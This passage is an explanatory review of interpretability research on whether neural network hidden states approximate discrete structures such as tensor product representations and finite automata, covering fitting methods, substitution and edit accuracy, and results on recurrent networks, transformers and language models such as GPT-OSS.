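# Approximating neural network representations with discrete structures, and how much error precise editing can tolerate

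## Hidden vectors, discrete structures and edits

A neural network turns an input into an output through long chains of arithmetic on lists of numbers, called vectors. Training adjusts the network's internal settings until its outputs are good, but no one specifies what scheme the vectors should follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that scheme. One line of research in it starts from the guess that the vectors lie close to structures with separate parts, such as a list whose first place holds one word and whose second place holds another. If the guess is right, a person who knows the structure can write a formula that reproduces the vectors, and can also change one part of a vector to make the network behave as if one part of its input were different.

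The guess matters because of an old puzzle. Linguists, logicians and programmers describe their subjects with symbols and rules for combining them, yet the systems that now do best at language, logic and code contain no explicit symbols. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that the vectors contain symbols implicitly. Other researchers view the vectors differently, but they all work with the same few ideas.

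### From tokens to vectors

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Most current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers, each computing one vector per token. GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose internal settings are public, has 25 layers by McCoy and colleagues' count, so it computes 75 vectors for "Dogs jump.", which has three tokens including the period. In the seven language models they studied, each vector holds between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. Such a vector is called a *hidden state*, meaning the vector a network computes at a given layer for an input or for one of its tokens. Some small networks have only one hidden state of interest per input. For instance, the first half of a list-reversing network can encode Q M Z in one vector, and the second half can output Z M Q from that vector alone.

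A transformer layer does not compute its vectors from scratch. It adds to the ones it receives, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lay out:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one token to another, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. A token's hidden state is its starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

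A later layer "reads" a hidden state by multiplying it by learned matrices. Attention uses three matrices to turn the vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the layer adds to the first token's vector. The MLP multiplies by another matrix and then applies a nonlinear function. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how, after the final layer, the model normalises the last hidden state and multiplies it by one more matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The model then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Changing a hidden state in a middle layer therefore affects the calculations in later layers and can change which token the model predicts.

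In most language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector for "Dogs" can't hold information about a later word such as "jump". The period is the first token whose vector could hold the whole sentence. To test whether it does, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the period's hidden state alone. On simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet.", the network recovered every word for all seven models and at every layer they tried.

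### Lists, sentences and machines

A *discrete structure* is a description built from separate, countable parts. A simple example is the list Q, M, Z, which has three letters in three positions. Each letter is a *filler* and the position it occupies is its *role*, so Q fills the role "first". There is no position between the second and the third, and no filler that is partly M and partly Z.

We can likewise assign grammatical roles to the words in "Cats chase dogs". *Cats* is the subject, *chase* the verb and *dogs* the object. We could equally well assign them the roles first, second and third. For any given network, it is an open question which roles, if any, its vectors distinguish.

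A two-state machine has no positions. One such machine reads a string of 0s and 1s and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It starts in the state "even", and each 1 flips the state while each 0 leaves it unchanged. After reading 1 0 1 1, it is in the state "odd" and keeps no other information about the string. The idea that a network might contain something like this is decades old. Barez and colleagues point to work from the 1990s that extracted such machines from recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time.

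Unlike a discrete structure, a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers that can each change by a tiny amount, and no part of it obviously corresponds to "subject". Any match between a hidden state and a discrete structure is a matter of degree.

### Adding concepts up

The simplest proposal for how a vector could carry meaning is that each concept has its own vector and the hidden state is the sum of these vectors. McCoy and colleagues give a toy example with two numbers per vector. If *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. The general claim, usually with each vector weighted by how strongly its concept is present, is called the linear representation hypothesis.

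Concepts that have been added together can be separated again if their vectors point in sufficiently different directions. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes the standard method, which is to take the inner product of the sum with a concept's direction. This measures how far the sum extends in that direction. In the toy case, the vectors for *dogs* and *jump* are about 80 degrees apart. The sum extends 2.35 along the *dogs* direction, where *dogs* alone would give 2.02, and the extra 0.33 comes from *jump*. With thousands of dimensions, this interference can be small even when there are more concepts than dimensions.

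In support of this picture, simple linear methods recover many concepts from hidden states, and adding a concept's direction to a hidden state can push the model's behaviour towards that concept. There are counterexamples, though, and Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

It also has a gap that no amount of fitting will close. Write e(cats) for the vector of *cats*, and so on. Then

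e(cats) + e(chase) + e(dogs) = e(dogs) + e(chase) + e(cats)

because addition ignores order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. So do 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and a duck sitting on a capybara gets the same vector as a capybara sitting on a duck. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with fruit: a sum of *red*, *green*, *apple* and *pear* fits a red apple and a green pear, and it fits a green apple and a red pear just as well. This is the *binding problem*, the question of how a network ties each element to its place or each property to its object. The name comes from neuroscience, and Greff and colleagues trace a simple form of the difficulty in artificial networks back to 1961.

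They also argued in 2020 that existing networks generalised poorly because they could not bind information flexibly. That claim now looks too strong for language models. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models on texts like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", with up to twenty such pairs, followed by a question such as who loves pie. The models retrieve the answer by combining the position of the clause, the word bound to the answer, and a direct pointer to the answer itself. An explicit model of this combination matched the language models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. So language models do bind information, but how their vectors represent the binding is still disputed.

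The plain sum can preserve order if every pairing has its own vector, with unrelated vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, but this requires many more vectors. One experiment by McCoy and colleagues used lists drawn from 300 nouns, with 12 possible positions. Giving every pairing its own vector would take 3,600 vectors, while one per noun and one per position takes 312. The separate vectors also wouldn't encode any relation between cats-as-subject and cats-as-object.

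The alternatives build the pairing from reusable parts. Wattenberg and Viégas describe multiplying the first item's vector x by a fixed matrix A and the second item's vector y by another fixed matrix B, then adding the results. The sum reflects the order of the items because Ax + By generally differs from Ay + Bx. A tensor product representation (TPR) takes the tensor product of each filler's vector and a vector for its role, then sums these products.

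### Rebuilding a vector and reading from it

An *approximation* here is a rule that maps a discrete structure to a vector. Its only input is the structure, such as "subject: cats, verb: chase, object: dogs", and it uses none of the network's own computations. To fit the rule, researchers run the *target model* (the trained network under study) on many inputs, record its hidden states, and adjust the rule's parameters so that its vectors match the recorded ones as closely as possible, usually by minimising the average squared difference. They then test the rule on inputs not used in the fitting.

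The *leftover* is the hidden state minus the rule's approximation of it. Suppose the hidden state for "dogs jump" is [2.7, 1.3] and the sum of concepts gives [2.6, 1.5]. The leftover is then [0.1, −0.2]. Any rule, even a poor one, splits a hidden state this way. The split is informative when the rule is much simpler than the network and the leftover is small, or large but without effect on the network's output.

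An older and more common method works in the opposite direction. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts some property of the input, such as whether the subject is plural. If it succeeds, this shows only that the property can be recovered from the vector. For example, if one number in a hidden state of 1,000 numbers always marks the plural, a probe could score 100% while the other 999 remained unexplained. Barez and colleagues add that later layers may never use the property, or that the probe may have detected something merely correlated with it.

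Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Decodability* that a property can be decodable from hidden states yet contribute little to reconstructing them. They studied a version of wav2vec2, a speech model, fine-tuned to tell speakers apart. A probe on its top layers could still identify speech sounds well above the baseline. They then tried to reconstruct the same hidden states from a set of known properties, leaving out one group at a time. Removing speaker identity made the fit far worse, but removing the speech sounds barely changed it, so the speech sounds accounted for a negligible share of what the vectors contained.

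Rebuilding a vector from a discrete structure supports a stronger claim than probing does, because the structure has to account for the whole vector, including parts that no probe was designed to test. McCoy and colleagues distinguish probes, which find structure *in* vectors, from their own method, which concerns the structure *of* vectors. But Shen and colleagues warn that rebuilding is still observation. A rule can match the hidden states well without showing that the network's later computation depends on the structure the rule describes. Testing that dependence requires intervening in the network while it runs.

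### Replacing a hidden state and editing one

Researchers can interfere with a hidden state in two ways, which test different things. In a *replacement*, the researcher swaps the entire hidden state for another vector. The new vector can be an approximation. McCoy and colleagues used approximations in GPT-OSS, replacing the vectors for the varying part of the input at every layer and then checking the model's answer. The new vector can also be a real hidden state from a different input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied a vector from a run on one text into a run on another and observed which name or food the model produced.

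An *edit*, in the sense that matters most here, changes part of a hidden state and leaves the rest. Take "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". To move the adjective to the lawyer, one subtracts the vector for *clever* in its old role and adds the vector for *clever* in its new one:

edited state = hidden state − v(clever, subject adjective) + v(clever, object adjective)

If the edit works, the network continues as if the input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The two v's come from the fitted rule, so the network doesn't need to be run on the second sentence. Edits can also use averages of real hidden states. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was given two entities, each with an attribute, and then asked about one of them. At the position of the question, the edit subtracted the average vector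 for "first pair" and added the one for "second pair". The edit counted as a success if the model named the other entity's attribute.

Replacing a hidden vector with its approximation discards the leftover, which is the difference between the two, and so tests whether the network can work without it. An edit instead adds the old sentence's leftover to the approximation for the new sentence. The error in the edited vector is therefore exactly the difference between the old sentence's leftover and the one the network would have produced for the new sentence.

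Researchers often use three measures to test whether a proposed structure approximates hidden states closely, and whether the approximation is close enough to guide edits. Explained variance (R²) is the share of the variation in hidden states that the approximation reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an approximation no better than always guessing the average vector. Substitution accuracy is how often the target model still gives the correct output when approximations replace its hidden states. This can differ from R². Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, report 99.97% substitution accuracy at an R² of 0.9385 for small networks handling digit sequences. Edit accuracy is how often an edit produces exactly the intended output, so an edit that moves *clever* to the lawyer but garbles the verb counts as a failure.

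## The view that encodings are approximate symbol structures

Paul Smolensky, R. Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos and Tal Linzen make the boldest claim about discrete structure. They hold that when a network learns a task that depends on how things are arranged, its hidden states end up close to tensor product representations (TPRs), even though nothing in the network's design calls for them. They also hold that the rest of the network relies on this structure to produce an output.

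Their reasons for expecting this are older than language models. In *Neurocompositional computing*, Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) argue that human intelligence combines two abilities that twentieth-century AI systems had only separately. A neural network that learns something about "lock" will apply it to "fasten" too, because training gives the two words nearby vectors. A symbolic program can't easily do that, since it treats the words as unrelated symbols, but it can combine "lock" and "-able" to handle "lockable", where the neural networks of the time tended to fail. People do both with a brain, which is a neural network, so there must be some way for patterns of neural activity to hold structured combinations of parts.

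Smolensky proposes that such patterns encode what a part is separately from where it occurs. The encodings of "unlock" and "lockable" both contain the same vector for "lock", although "lock" is the right-hand part of the first word and the left-hand part of the second. Whatever the network has learned about "lock" then applies in both positions.

### Building a tensor product representation

In a TPR, every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. Their tensor product (or outer product), f ⊗ r, multiplies each number in f by each number in r and arranges the results in a grid. If *cats* is [2, 1] and *subject* is [1, 3], then *cats* ⊗ *subject* is a grid with [2, 6] as its top row and [1, 3] as its bottom row. If *object* is [2, 1], then *cats* ⊗ *object* has the rows [4, 2] and [2, 1]. The same *cats* vector gives a different grid in each role. Adding the grids for all the filler-role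 pairs gives one grid for the whole structure.

Hidden states are lists of numbers, not grids, and their length depends on the network. McCoy and colleagues therefore add a last step, an affine map, which multiplies the unrolled grid by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b:

encoding = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

The map is needed partly to make the sizes match. If a network's hidden states had 127 numbers, an unaltered grid could match them only if the filler vectors or the role vectors had a single number each, because 127 is prime. The map also corrects for differences that don't matter. Two networks might use the same scheme with their coordinates shuffled, stretched or rotated, much as one person measures height in feet and another in metres.

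The smallest example uses two-letter strings. Let A be 1, B be 2 and C be 3, and let the role *first* be [1, 0] and the role *second* be [0, 1]. Leave out W and b for now. Then

CA = 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1]

while AC is [1, 3], so the encoding preserves order. To replace the A in CA with a B, subtract the term for A in second place and add the term for B in second place:

[3, 1] − [0, 1] + [0, 2] = [3, 2]

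which is exactly the encoding of CB.

In this example anyone can read the letters off the vector. An affine map hides them without destroying the pattern. Let W have the rows [2, 1] and [−1, 1], and let b be [5, 0]. Now CA is [12, −2] and CB is [13, −1], and neither looks like a pair of letters. The same edit still works. The term for A in second place has become [1, 1] and the term for B in second place [2, 2], and

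[12, −2] − [1, 1] + [2, 2] = [13, −1]

Replacing one letter changes both numbers by a definite amount. The vector b doesn't affect this change, because it is the same before and after the edit. If a trained network's hidden states have this form, but with thousands of numbers instead of two, their structure would be simple to describe even though someone looking at the numbers couldn't see it.

A later layer must also recover the fillers, which it can do with linear arithmetic. Smolensky calls this *unbinding*. Suppose the roles overlap, with *first* as [1, 0] and *second* as [1, 1]. CA is then [3, 0] + [1, 1] = [4, 1]. The vector [1, −1] recovers the first letter because its inner product is 1 with *first* and 0 with *second*. Its inner product with [4, 1] is 3, which is C. Likewise, the vector [0, 1] recovers the second letter, giving 1, which is A.

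Such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Three role vectors in two dimensions can't be linearly independent, so reading out one filler would pick up traces of another. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be accurate in practice without linear independence. A matrix W that shrinks the grid can cause the same kind of interference.

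### Fitting a TPR to a trained network

Smolensky presented TPRs in 1987, and at greater length in 1990, as a way to design networks that could represent symbol structures. In the 1990 paper, which McCoy and colleagues quote, he said he thought the learning methods of the day were too weak for a network to acquire linguistic representations. If networks ever did acquire them, he wrote, someone would still have to explain how the representations worked, and he expected the explanation to need an analysis like his.

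To test this, the group developed DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". For a list-reversing network, they adjust a TPR's filler vectors, role vectors, W and b to fit the vectors produced by the encoder, the network's first half. They then give the decoder, the second half, the TPR's vectors in place of the encoder's and measure substitution accuracy, the share of outputs in which every letter is correct. The decoder is not retrained, so it cannot adapt to the new vectors.

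Before fitting, the researchers have to decide which roles to use. For lists of letters they compare five role schemes, which assign the following roles to the list Q M Z C:

| Letter | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1st | 4th from the end | 0 left, 3 right | edge and M | in the list |
| M | 2nd | 3rd from the end | 1 left, 2 right | Q and Z | in the list |
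| Z | 3rd | 2nd from the end | 2 left, 1 right | M and C | in the list |
| C | 4th | 1st from the end | 3 left, 0 right | Z and edge | in the list |

A bidirectional role gives the number of letters on each side of a position. Earlier psychological research found that people encode the positions of letters in spelling this way. Wickelroles, named after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, identify a position by its two neighbours, one of which can be the edge of the list. In a bag of words, every letter has the same role, so the TPR reduces to a sum that ignores order.

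The fit could easily fail. Once a researcher has chosen the roles, a TPR can only add up fixed contributions, one for each filler-role pair. With left-to-right roles, every TPR has to satisfy

TPR(Q M Z) − TPR(Q S) + TPR(V S) = TPR(V M Z)

because the terms for Q and S cancel. A network full of nonlinear steps has no obligation to obey such an equation.

### The first results, on recurrent networks

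*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and applied it to recurrent networks that copied sequences of up to six digits. For networks that read and wrote from left to right, bidirectional roles gave a substitution accuracy above 0.99. Left-to-right roles reached 0.87 and right-to-left roles only 0.11, so these networks mainly encoded each digit's position from the left. Other networks processed the digits in the order of a branching tree, and only roles based on positions in that tree fitted them well.

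None of the tested schemes fit the bidirectional networks, which also copied only 83% of the sequences correctly. These networks may have used untested roles, an encoding that isn't a TPR, or no reliable encoding of order.

How well each role scheme fit depended heavily on the network's task. When the network had to reverse the digits, right-to-left roles scored 0.99 and left-to-right roles 0.06. When it had to sort them into ascending order, so that the original order no longer mattered, all six schemes scored between 0.88 and 0.92, including the bag of words. The researchers also paired different kinds of encoder and decoder, and found that the decoder largely determined which roles the vectors followed, so the encoding apparently took a form that was useful to the decoder.

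The method was much less successful on four models of the time that turned English sentences into vectors. The researchers trained classifiers on the real vectors and checked whether they gave the same answers for the approximations. For judging sentiment, paraphrase and similarity, structured roles did no better than a bag of words. For deciding whether one sentence follows from another, tree roles did help with SPINN, a model that builds sentence vectors along a parse tree. The answers agreed 76% of the time with tree roles, against 58% with the bag of words. For Skip-thought, no scheme got past 37% agreement. This is probably because the training tasks depended little on word order. Other researchers had already scored well on the same inference data with a model that ignored order completely. So from the beginning, the group claimed that networks learn structured encodings when their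 task requires them.

That left open what to do when a task requires structure but every hand-made scheme fails. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, using SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into actions such as "turn left, turn left, jump". Their recurrent network translated 98.47% of the test commands correctly, but the best hand-made scheme, Wickelroles, reached a substitution accuracy of only 44%, and bidirectional roles reached 11%.

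The researchers replaced the hand-made roles with a second network, ROLE, which takes the command as input and assigns each word a role from a set of 50 unlabelled ones. Its training favours a single role for each word but allows a blend of several. With these learned roles, substitution accuracy rose to 94.83%. Forcing one role per word after training lowered accuracy to 81.71%, but refitting the vectors with those single roles raised it to 92.44%, only 2.39 points below the version that allowed blends.

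The roles that ROLE learned were interpretable. It gave the word "and" its own role, 30. Role 17 appeared only in commands containing "after", so its presence signals to the decoder that the second part must be carried out first. In those commands, ROLE assigned role 8 to the last word before "after" and role 46 to the last word of the command, the two places where "twice" or "thrice" can occur. Soulos and colleagues turned these regularities into an explicit procedure, which correctly predicted the role of every word in 98.7% of the test commands.

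In a workshop version of the paper, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues also tested ROLE on encoders they had built as TPRs, so they knew the true roles. ROLE recovered the roles perfectly when they were left-to-right positions. When the roles were positions in a tree, the approximations worked as well as the original vectors (98.61% against 98.62%), but the learned roles matched the true ones only partly, scoring 0.815 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. An approximation can therefore work almost perfectly with roles that differ somewhat from the network's own.

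When a TPR fits badly, its defenders can always reply that they haven't found the right roles yet, which makes the theory hard to refute. This reply was correct for SCAN, but it remains only a possibility for the bidirectional copying networks.

### Four architectures and three letter tasks

In an August 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues extend the method well beyond recurrent networks. Their first experiments still use lists of one to six letters. Given Q M Z V R, a network has to copy the list, reverse it, or interleave it by taking letters alternately from the two ends, which gives Q R M V Z. Each task has 50,000 training and 5,000 test examples.

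The researchers trained four kinds of network. A multi-layer perceptron takes in the whole list at once and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) takes it in letter by letter, but both produce a single vector. A standard transformer produces one vector per letter, and each vector may only need to hold that letter and its position, so this network is a weak test of how several items are combined in one vector. The researchers therefore designed a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder receives only the vector at the first letter, so that vector has to hold the entire list.

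They trained ten copies of every network on every task, each starting from different random values, and fitted all five role schemes to each copy, for a total of 600 fits. Bidirectional roles gave an average substitution accuracy above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task. The exception was the bottleneck transformer on reversal, at 0.973. For the GRU on reversal, the worst of the ten copies scored 0.9998.

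The other schemes mostly failed where expected. Left-to-right roles generally suited copying and right-to-left roles suited reversal, while interleaving usually needed bidirectional roles. The bag of words failed on all three tasks. Wickelroles did worse than bidirectional roles in every case, even though there are 729 wickelroles and only 21 bidirectional roles, so having more adjustable vectors does not by itself produce a good fit.

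Sorting was again the weaker case. A bag of words now approximated all four kinds of network at least reasonably well, but no scheme did very well for the standard transformer or the GRU. Their best scores were 0.871, using roles based on each letter's place in the alphabetical order, and 0.935, using Wickelroles, respectively. The perceptron and the bottleneck transformer both reached 0.979. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the sorting networks may follow a TPR only roughly, or may use a mixture of roles that none of the tested schemes contains. For most of the networks, bidirectional roles still did better than the bag of words, so the vectors kept some information about order that the task didn't need.

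Bidirectional roles contain all the information that left-to-right roles do, so they would fit a network that counted only from the left equally well. A good fit with bidirectional roles shows that the TPR captures all the information the decoder needs, but not that the network distinguishes all 21 positions.

### The period in seven language models

In language models, the natural vector to approximate is the hidden state at the period, which can encode the whole sentence before it. McCoy and colleagues took this vector from five layers, ranging from the first to the last, in each of seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. The inputs were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet.", and complex sentences such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer."

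The researchers scored each approximation using the networks they had trained to reconstruct the text from the period's hidden states. Given the real hidden states, these networks typically recovered more than 85% of the lists and more than half of the complex sentences, where one wrong word counts as a failure. The researchers then replaced the real states with TPR approximations, which the networks had not been trained on.

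For simple sentences, the three roles *subject*, *verb* and *object* gave perfect scores. For lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real hidden states. A scheme that identifies each noun by the word before it did clearly worse, even though it had 301 roles and the bidirectional scheme had only 12.

The complex sentences allow a comparison between word order and grammar, because the same grammatical position can fall at different places in the sentence. In the syntactic scheme, a word's role is its path through the grammatical tree, such as "adjective of the subject of the main verb". Bidirectional roles, which are assigned only by counting words, did substantially better than syntactic roles in all seven models. They even scored better than the real hidden states, which bears on how to measure closeness.

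The reconstruction networks had learned to output words in order, which might favour a scheme based on order, so the researchers trained new ones to output a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead. Bidirectional roles still did best. The vector at the period seems to hold something close to a numbered list of words, from which a capable decoder can derive the grammar.

McCoy and colleagues point out that these experiments fed the approximations to a new network trained to read them, not to the language model. The results show what the period's vector contains, but the language model might never use that information.

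### Replacing an entire input in GPT-OSS

To close that gap they turned to GPT-OSS-20b and let the model read the approximations itself. They gave it six tasks from domains that people have long described with symbols:

| Task | Example input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
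| Code execution | A Python function that puts "Q" at the front of a list, applied to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passivization | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Tense change | The detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the spy. | The detective who recommends the astronauts recognizes the spy. |
| Question formation | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? |

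Some of the real inputs are harder than these. The code task defines two functions and two lists and then calls one function on one list, so the model must track which name goes with which definition. The language tasks add adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses.

The researchers fitted one TPR model for each of the 25 layers. They left alone the instructions and worked examples at the start of the prompt, which never vary. At every layer, they replaced the vector of every later prompt token with the TPR model's output, so none of GPT-OSS's own vectors for the problem remained. GPT-OSS then generated its answer.

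Here the researchers compared role schemes that differ in two ways. Each token's vector might encode only that token or also all the tokens before it. The roles might be plain positions in the text or positions that matter for the task, such as "second letter of the list named x". In "The spy helped the poet", the fullest scheme assigns three pairs to the vector for *helped*: *The* as the subject's article, *spy* as the subject noun and *helped* as the verb. Each of these roles is specific to vectors at the verb, so *spy* has a different role in the vector for *poet*. The researchers made this distinction because a subject may affect a verb differently from how it affects an object.

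The fullest scheme gave the best results on all six tasks. With its own vectors, GPT-OSS scored 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passivization and over 96% on the other four. With the approximations, the largest average drop was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic. Because schemes with one pair per vector did worse, McCoy and colleagues conclude that each hidden state combines information about its own token with information about earlier ones.

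The strongest evidence for this view comes from replacing a transformer's encodings of a logic problem. The model has billions of parameters and processes the problem through 25 layers of attention and nonlinear functions. One short equation, with values fitted separately for each layer, can replace everything those layers produce for the problem's text, and the model still answers about as well as before.

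However, the equation relies on a parser that the researchers wrote to identify which token is the subject noun, which numbers have a minus sign, or which function a line of code belongs to. GPT-OSS has to compute this from the text. The experiment shows that the vectors can be written in terms of the correct analysis, but the equation doesn't derive that analysis.

The advantage of task-specific roles also varies by task, and on the three language tasks plain positions did only slightly worse. The researchers argue, partly from edits, that GPT-OSS follows grammatical structure on those tasks. If they are right, its vectors for individual words reflect grammatical structure more than the vector at the period does, which would fit earlier studies that found a good deal of syntax in language models.

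### Three positions on symbols

These results enter a debate that cognitive scientists have carried on since the 1980s. McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions in it.

- *Eliminativism* holds that theories of the mind can do without symbols. A description in terms of symbols may roughly match what a neural network does, but the real explanation lies in the network's own computations. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland are its best-known early advocates.
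- *Implementationalism* holds that a neural network can behave like a symbol system only by being one underneath. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued for this in 1988.
- *Limitivism*, which Smolensky proposed in the same year, holds that neural networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realise them only approximately.

The group argues that language models have implicit symbols, so their success doesn't support eliminativism even though they have no explicit ones. On this view, if a formula written in terms of fillers and roles can replace a network's own vectors, then symbols belong in the explanation of how the network works.

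They reject implementationalism because the match is not exact. Substitution accuracy usually falls a little short of the network's own accuracy, and edits to single parts of a structure in GPT-OSS succeed about 90% of the time, whereas a true symbol system would never fail. They also argue that the approximations would do better than the model's own vectors on complex sentences, as they do, if those vectors contained a noisy version of the structure that the TPR represents without noise.

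The argument against eliminativism is the more convincing of the two. Limitivism predicts an imperfect fit, but a perfectly symbolic network would also fit imperfectly if the researchers had chosen slightly wrong roles. The "limit" is also vague, because McCoy and colleagues take no position on whether networks would come closer to exact symbols with more training, greater size, higher numerical precision or less noise. They leave the question of how the structure develops during training to future work, so none of their experiments has yet followed a network towards the limit.

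Under limitivism, encodings deviate from exact symbols. The group thinks these deviations may help networks combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of natural language, though they could also be noise. TPRs allow for in-between cases because a role vector can lie halfway between two others. Smolensky and colleagues give the example of the French phrase *petit ami*, in which the *t* sound belongs partly to the end of the first word and partly to the beginning of the second. A TPR can encode this by attaching *t* to a blend of the two roles. The 2026 experiments used only whole, separate roles, so they don't test this possibility.

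Neural networks also often fail to generalise in the way that symbols should allow. In one earlier study, networks that had met the word "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. If *hedgehog* and *object* each had a reusable vector, the new combination should have been easy. McCoy and colleagues reply that training may shape the vectors into a regular pattern only for the combinations it includes. They compare this to a lookup table of word vectors, where *king* − *man* + *woman* may be close to *queen*. If the training text had never contained *queen*, its entry would be arbitrary and the pattern would break. The reply is coherent, but they offer it as a hypothesis for others to test. Even if it is right, the networks fall short of a full symbol system, which would handle the new combination.

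### What the method leaves out

DISCOVER describes finished vectors and does not explain how a network makes them. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to biologists who study the structure of a complete feather rather than how feathers grow. Most networks contain no operation that computes a tensor product, so they must produce these vectors in some other way. Soulos and colleagues had suggested looking at partial inputs to see how the vector for "jump right" changes when the next word is "twice". How later layers process the structure is also an open question.

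DISCOVER also can't show that a network uses the tensor product specifically. Researchers have proposed several other ways to combine fillers and roles in a vector, such as holographic reduced representations, which compress each pair into a vector no longer than its parts. All the major ones are special cases of a TPR followed by a linear map, so DISCOVER would fit a network that used any of them. The group therefore claims only what they have in common, which is that some kind of multiplication joins a filler to its role and addition combines the pairs.

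Every sentence, sum and program comes from a template, and the fitted equation applies only to inputs of that form. The tasks are also fully systematic, meaning that a short program could solve each one perfectly. Most uses of language are not like this, and neural networks handle them better than any known symbolic program does. A TPR might describe those cases less well, and they are where language models have made the most difference.

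Finally, a person has to supply the roles. McCoy and colleagues chose this deliberately, because it is easier to study how networks represent structure in domains where researchers already have a good idea of what the structure is. They used the same roles at all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, though they acknowledge that different layers probably encode different things. Nobody has a complete list of the roles for text in general, and McCoy and colleagues expect that extending the method to it will require a version that finds fillers and roles without having them specified in advance.

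## The view that discrete units should be learned from the network

Other researchers look for units that recur in the hidden states and work out afterwards what each one stands for, rather than choosing fillers and roles in advance. They have looked for the states of a machine (the oldest approach), entries in a fixed list of vectors, and directions that each matter on only a few inputs.

### Finding a machine in a recurrent network

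A *finite automaton* is a machine like the even-or-odd one described earlier, with a small, fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for every state and symbol. A recurrent network also updates its hidden state after each symbol. To find an automaton in a network, researchers divide the possible hidden states into regions and treat all the hidden states in a region as one state of the automaton.

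The difficulty is deciding where to put the boundaries. In 1996 Omlin and Giles divided the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals and demonstrated this on networks with eight such numbers. With 50 numbers, even halving each range gives about a thousand trillion regions. Other researchers sorted hidden states into clusters but had to guess the number of clusters in advance.

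Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, draw boundaries only where the network's behaviour requires them. They use Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which they answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string. Checking this directly is infeasible, so they compare the proposed automaton with a rougher one made from regions of the network's hidden space, which starts as a single region.

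Suppose the network accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. The hidden states after 1 and after 11 begin in the same region, but Angluin's algorithm proposes an automaton that puts the two strings in different states. The two automata now disagree, and running the network on both strings settles the matter. It accepts 1 and rejects 11, so a classifier draws a boundary between their hidden states. Had the network contradicted the proposed automaton instead, the string would have become a counterexample, and Angluin's algorithm would have used it to propose a better automaton. The process stops when the two automata agree or when time runs out. (In practice the first split is cruder and cuts along about ten dimensions at once, because the process otherwise tends to stop too early.)

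This method recovered the correct automaton from every GRU trained on seven small benchmark languages, in under two seconds each time. It also recovered the exact automaton for 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated automata. When Weiss and colleagues tried equal intervals on some of these networks, they could not extract a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

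Extraction also exposed networks that had learned something other than the intended language. One network had classified simple email addresses perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, extraction showed that the network also accepted "25.net", which is not an email address. After three minutes, the proposed automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes this network. They found such cases "annoyingly frequent".

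If a network follows a two-state automaton with a few exceptions, the algorithm adds states to cover them, whereas they would only lower the accuracy of a TPR fit to slightly below 100%. The automaton also describes the network's behaviour more than its vectors, so two networks that accept the same strings should yield the same automaton even if they encode those strings differently. Only the regions connect the automaton to the hidden states, and Weiss and colleagues did not test the regions by changing a hidden state.

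### How a continuous network can become discrete

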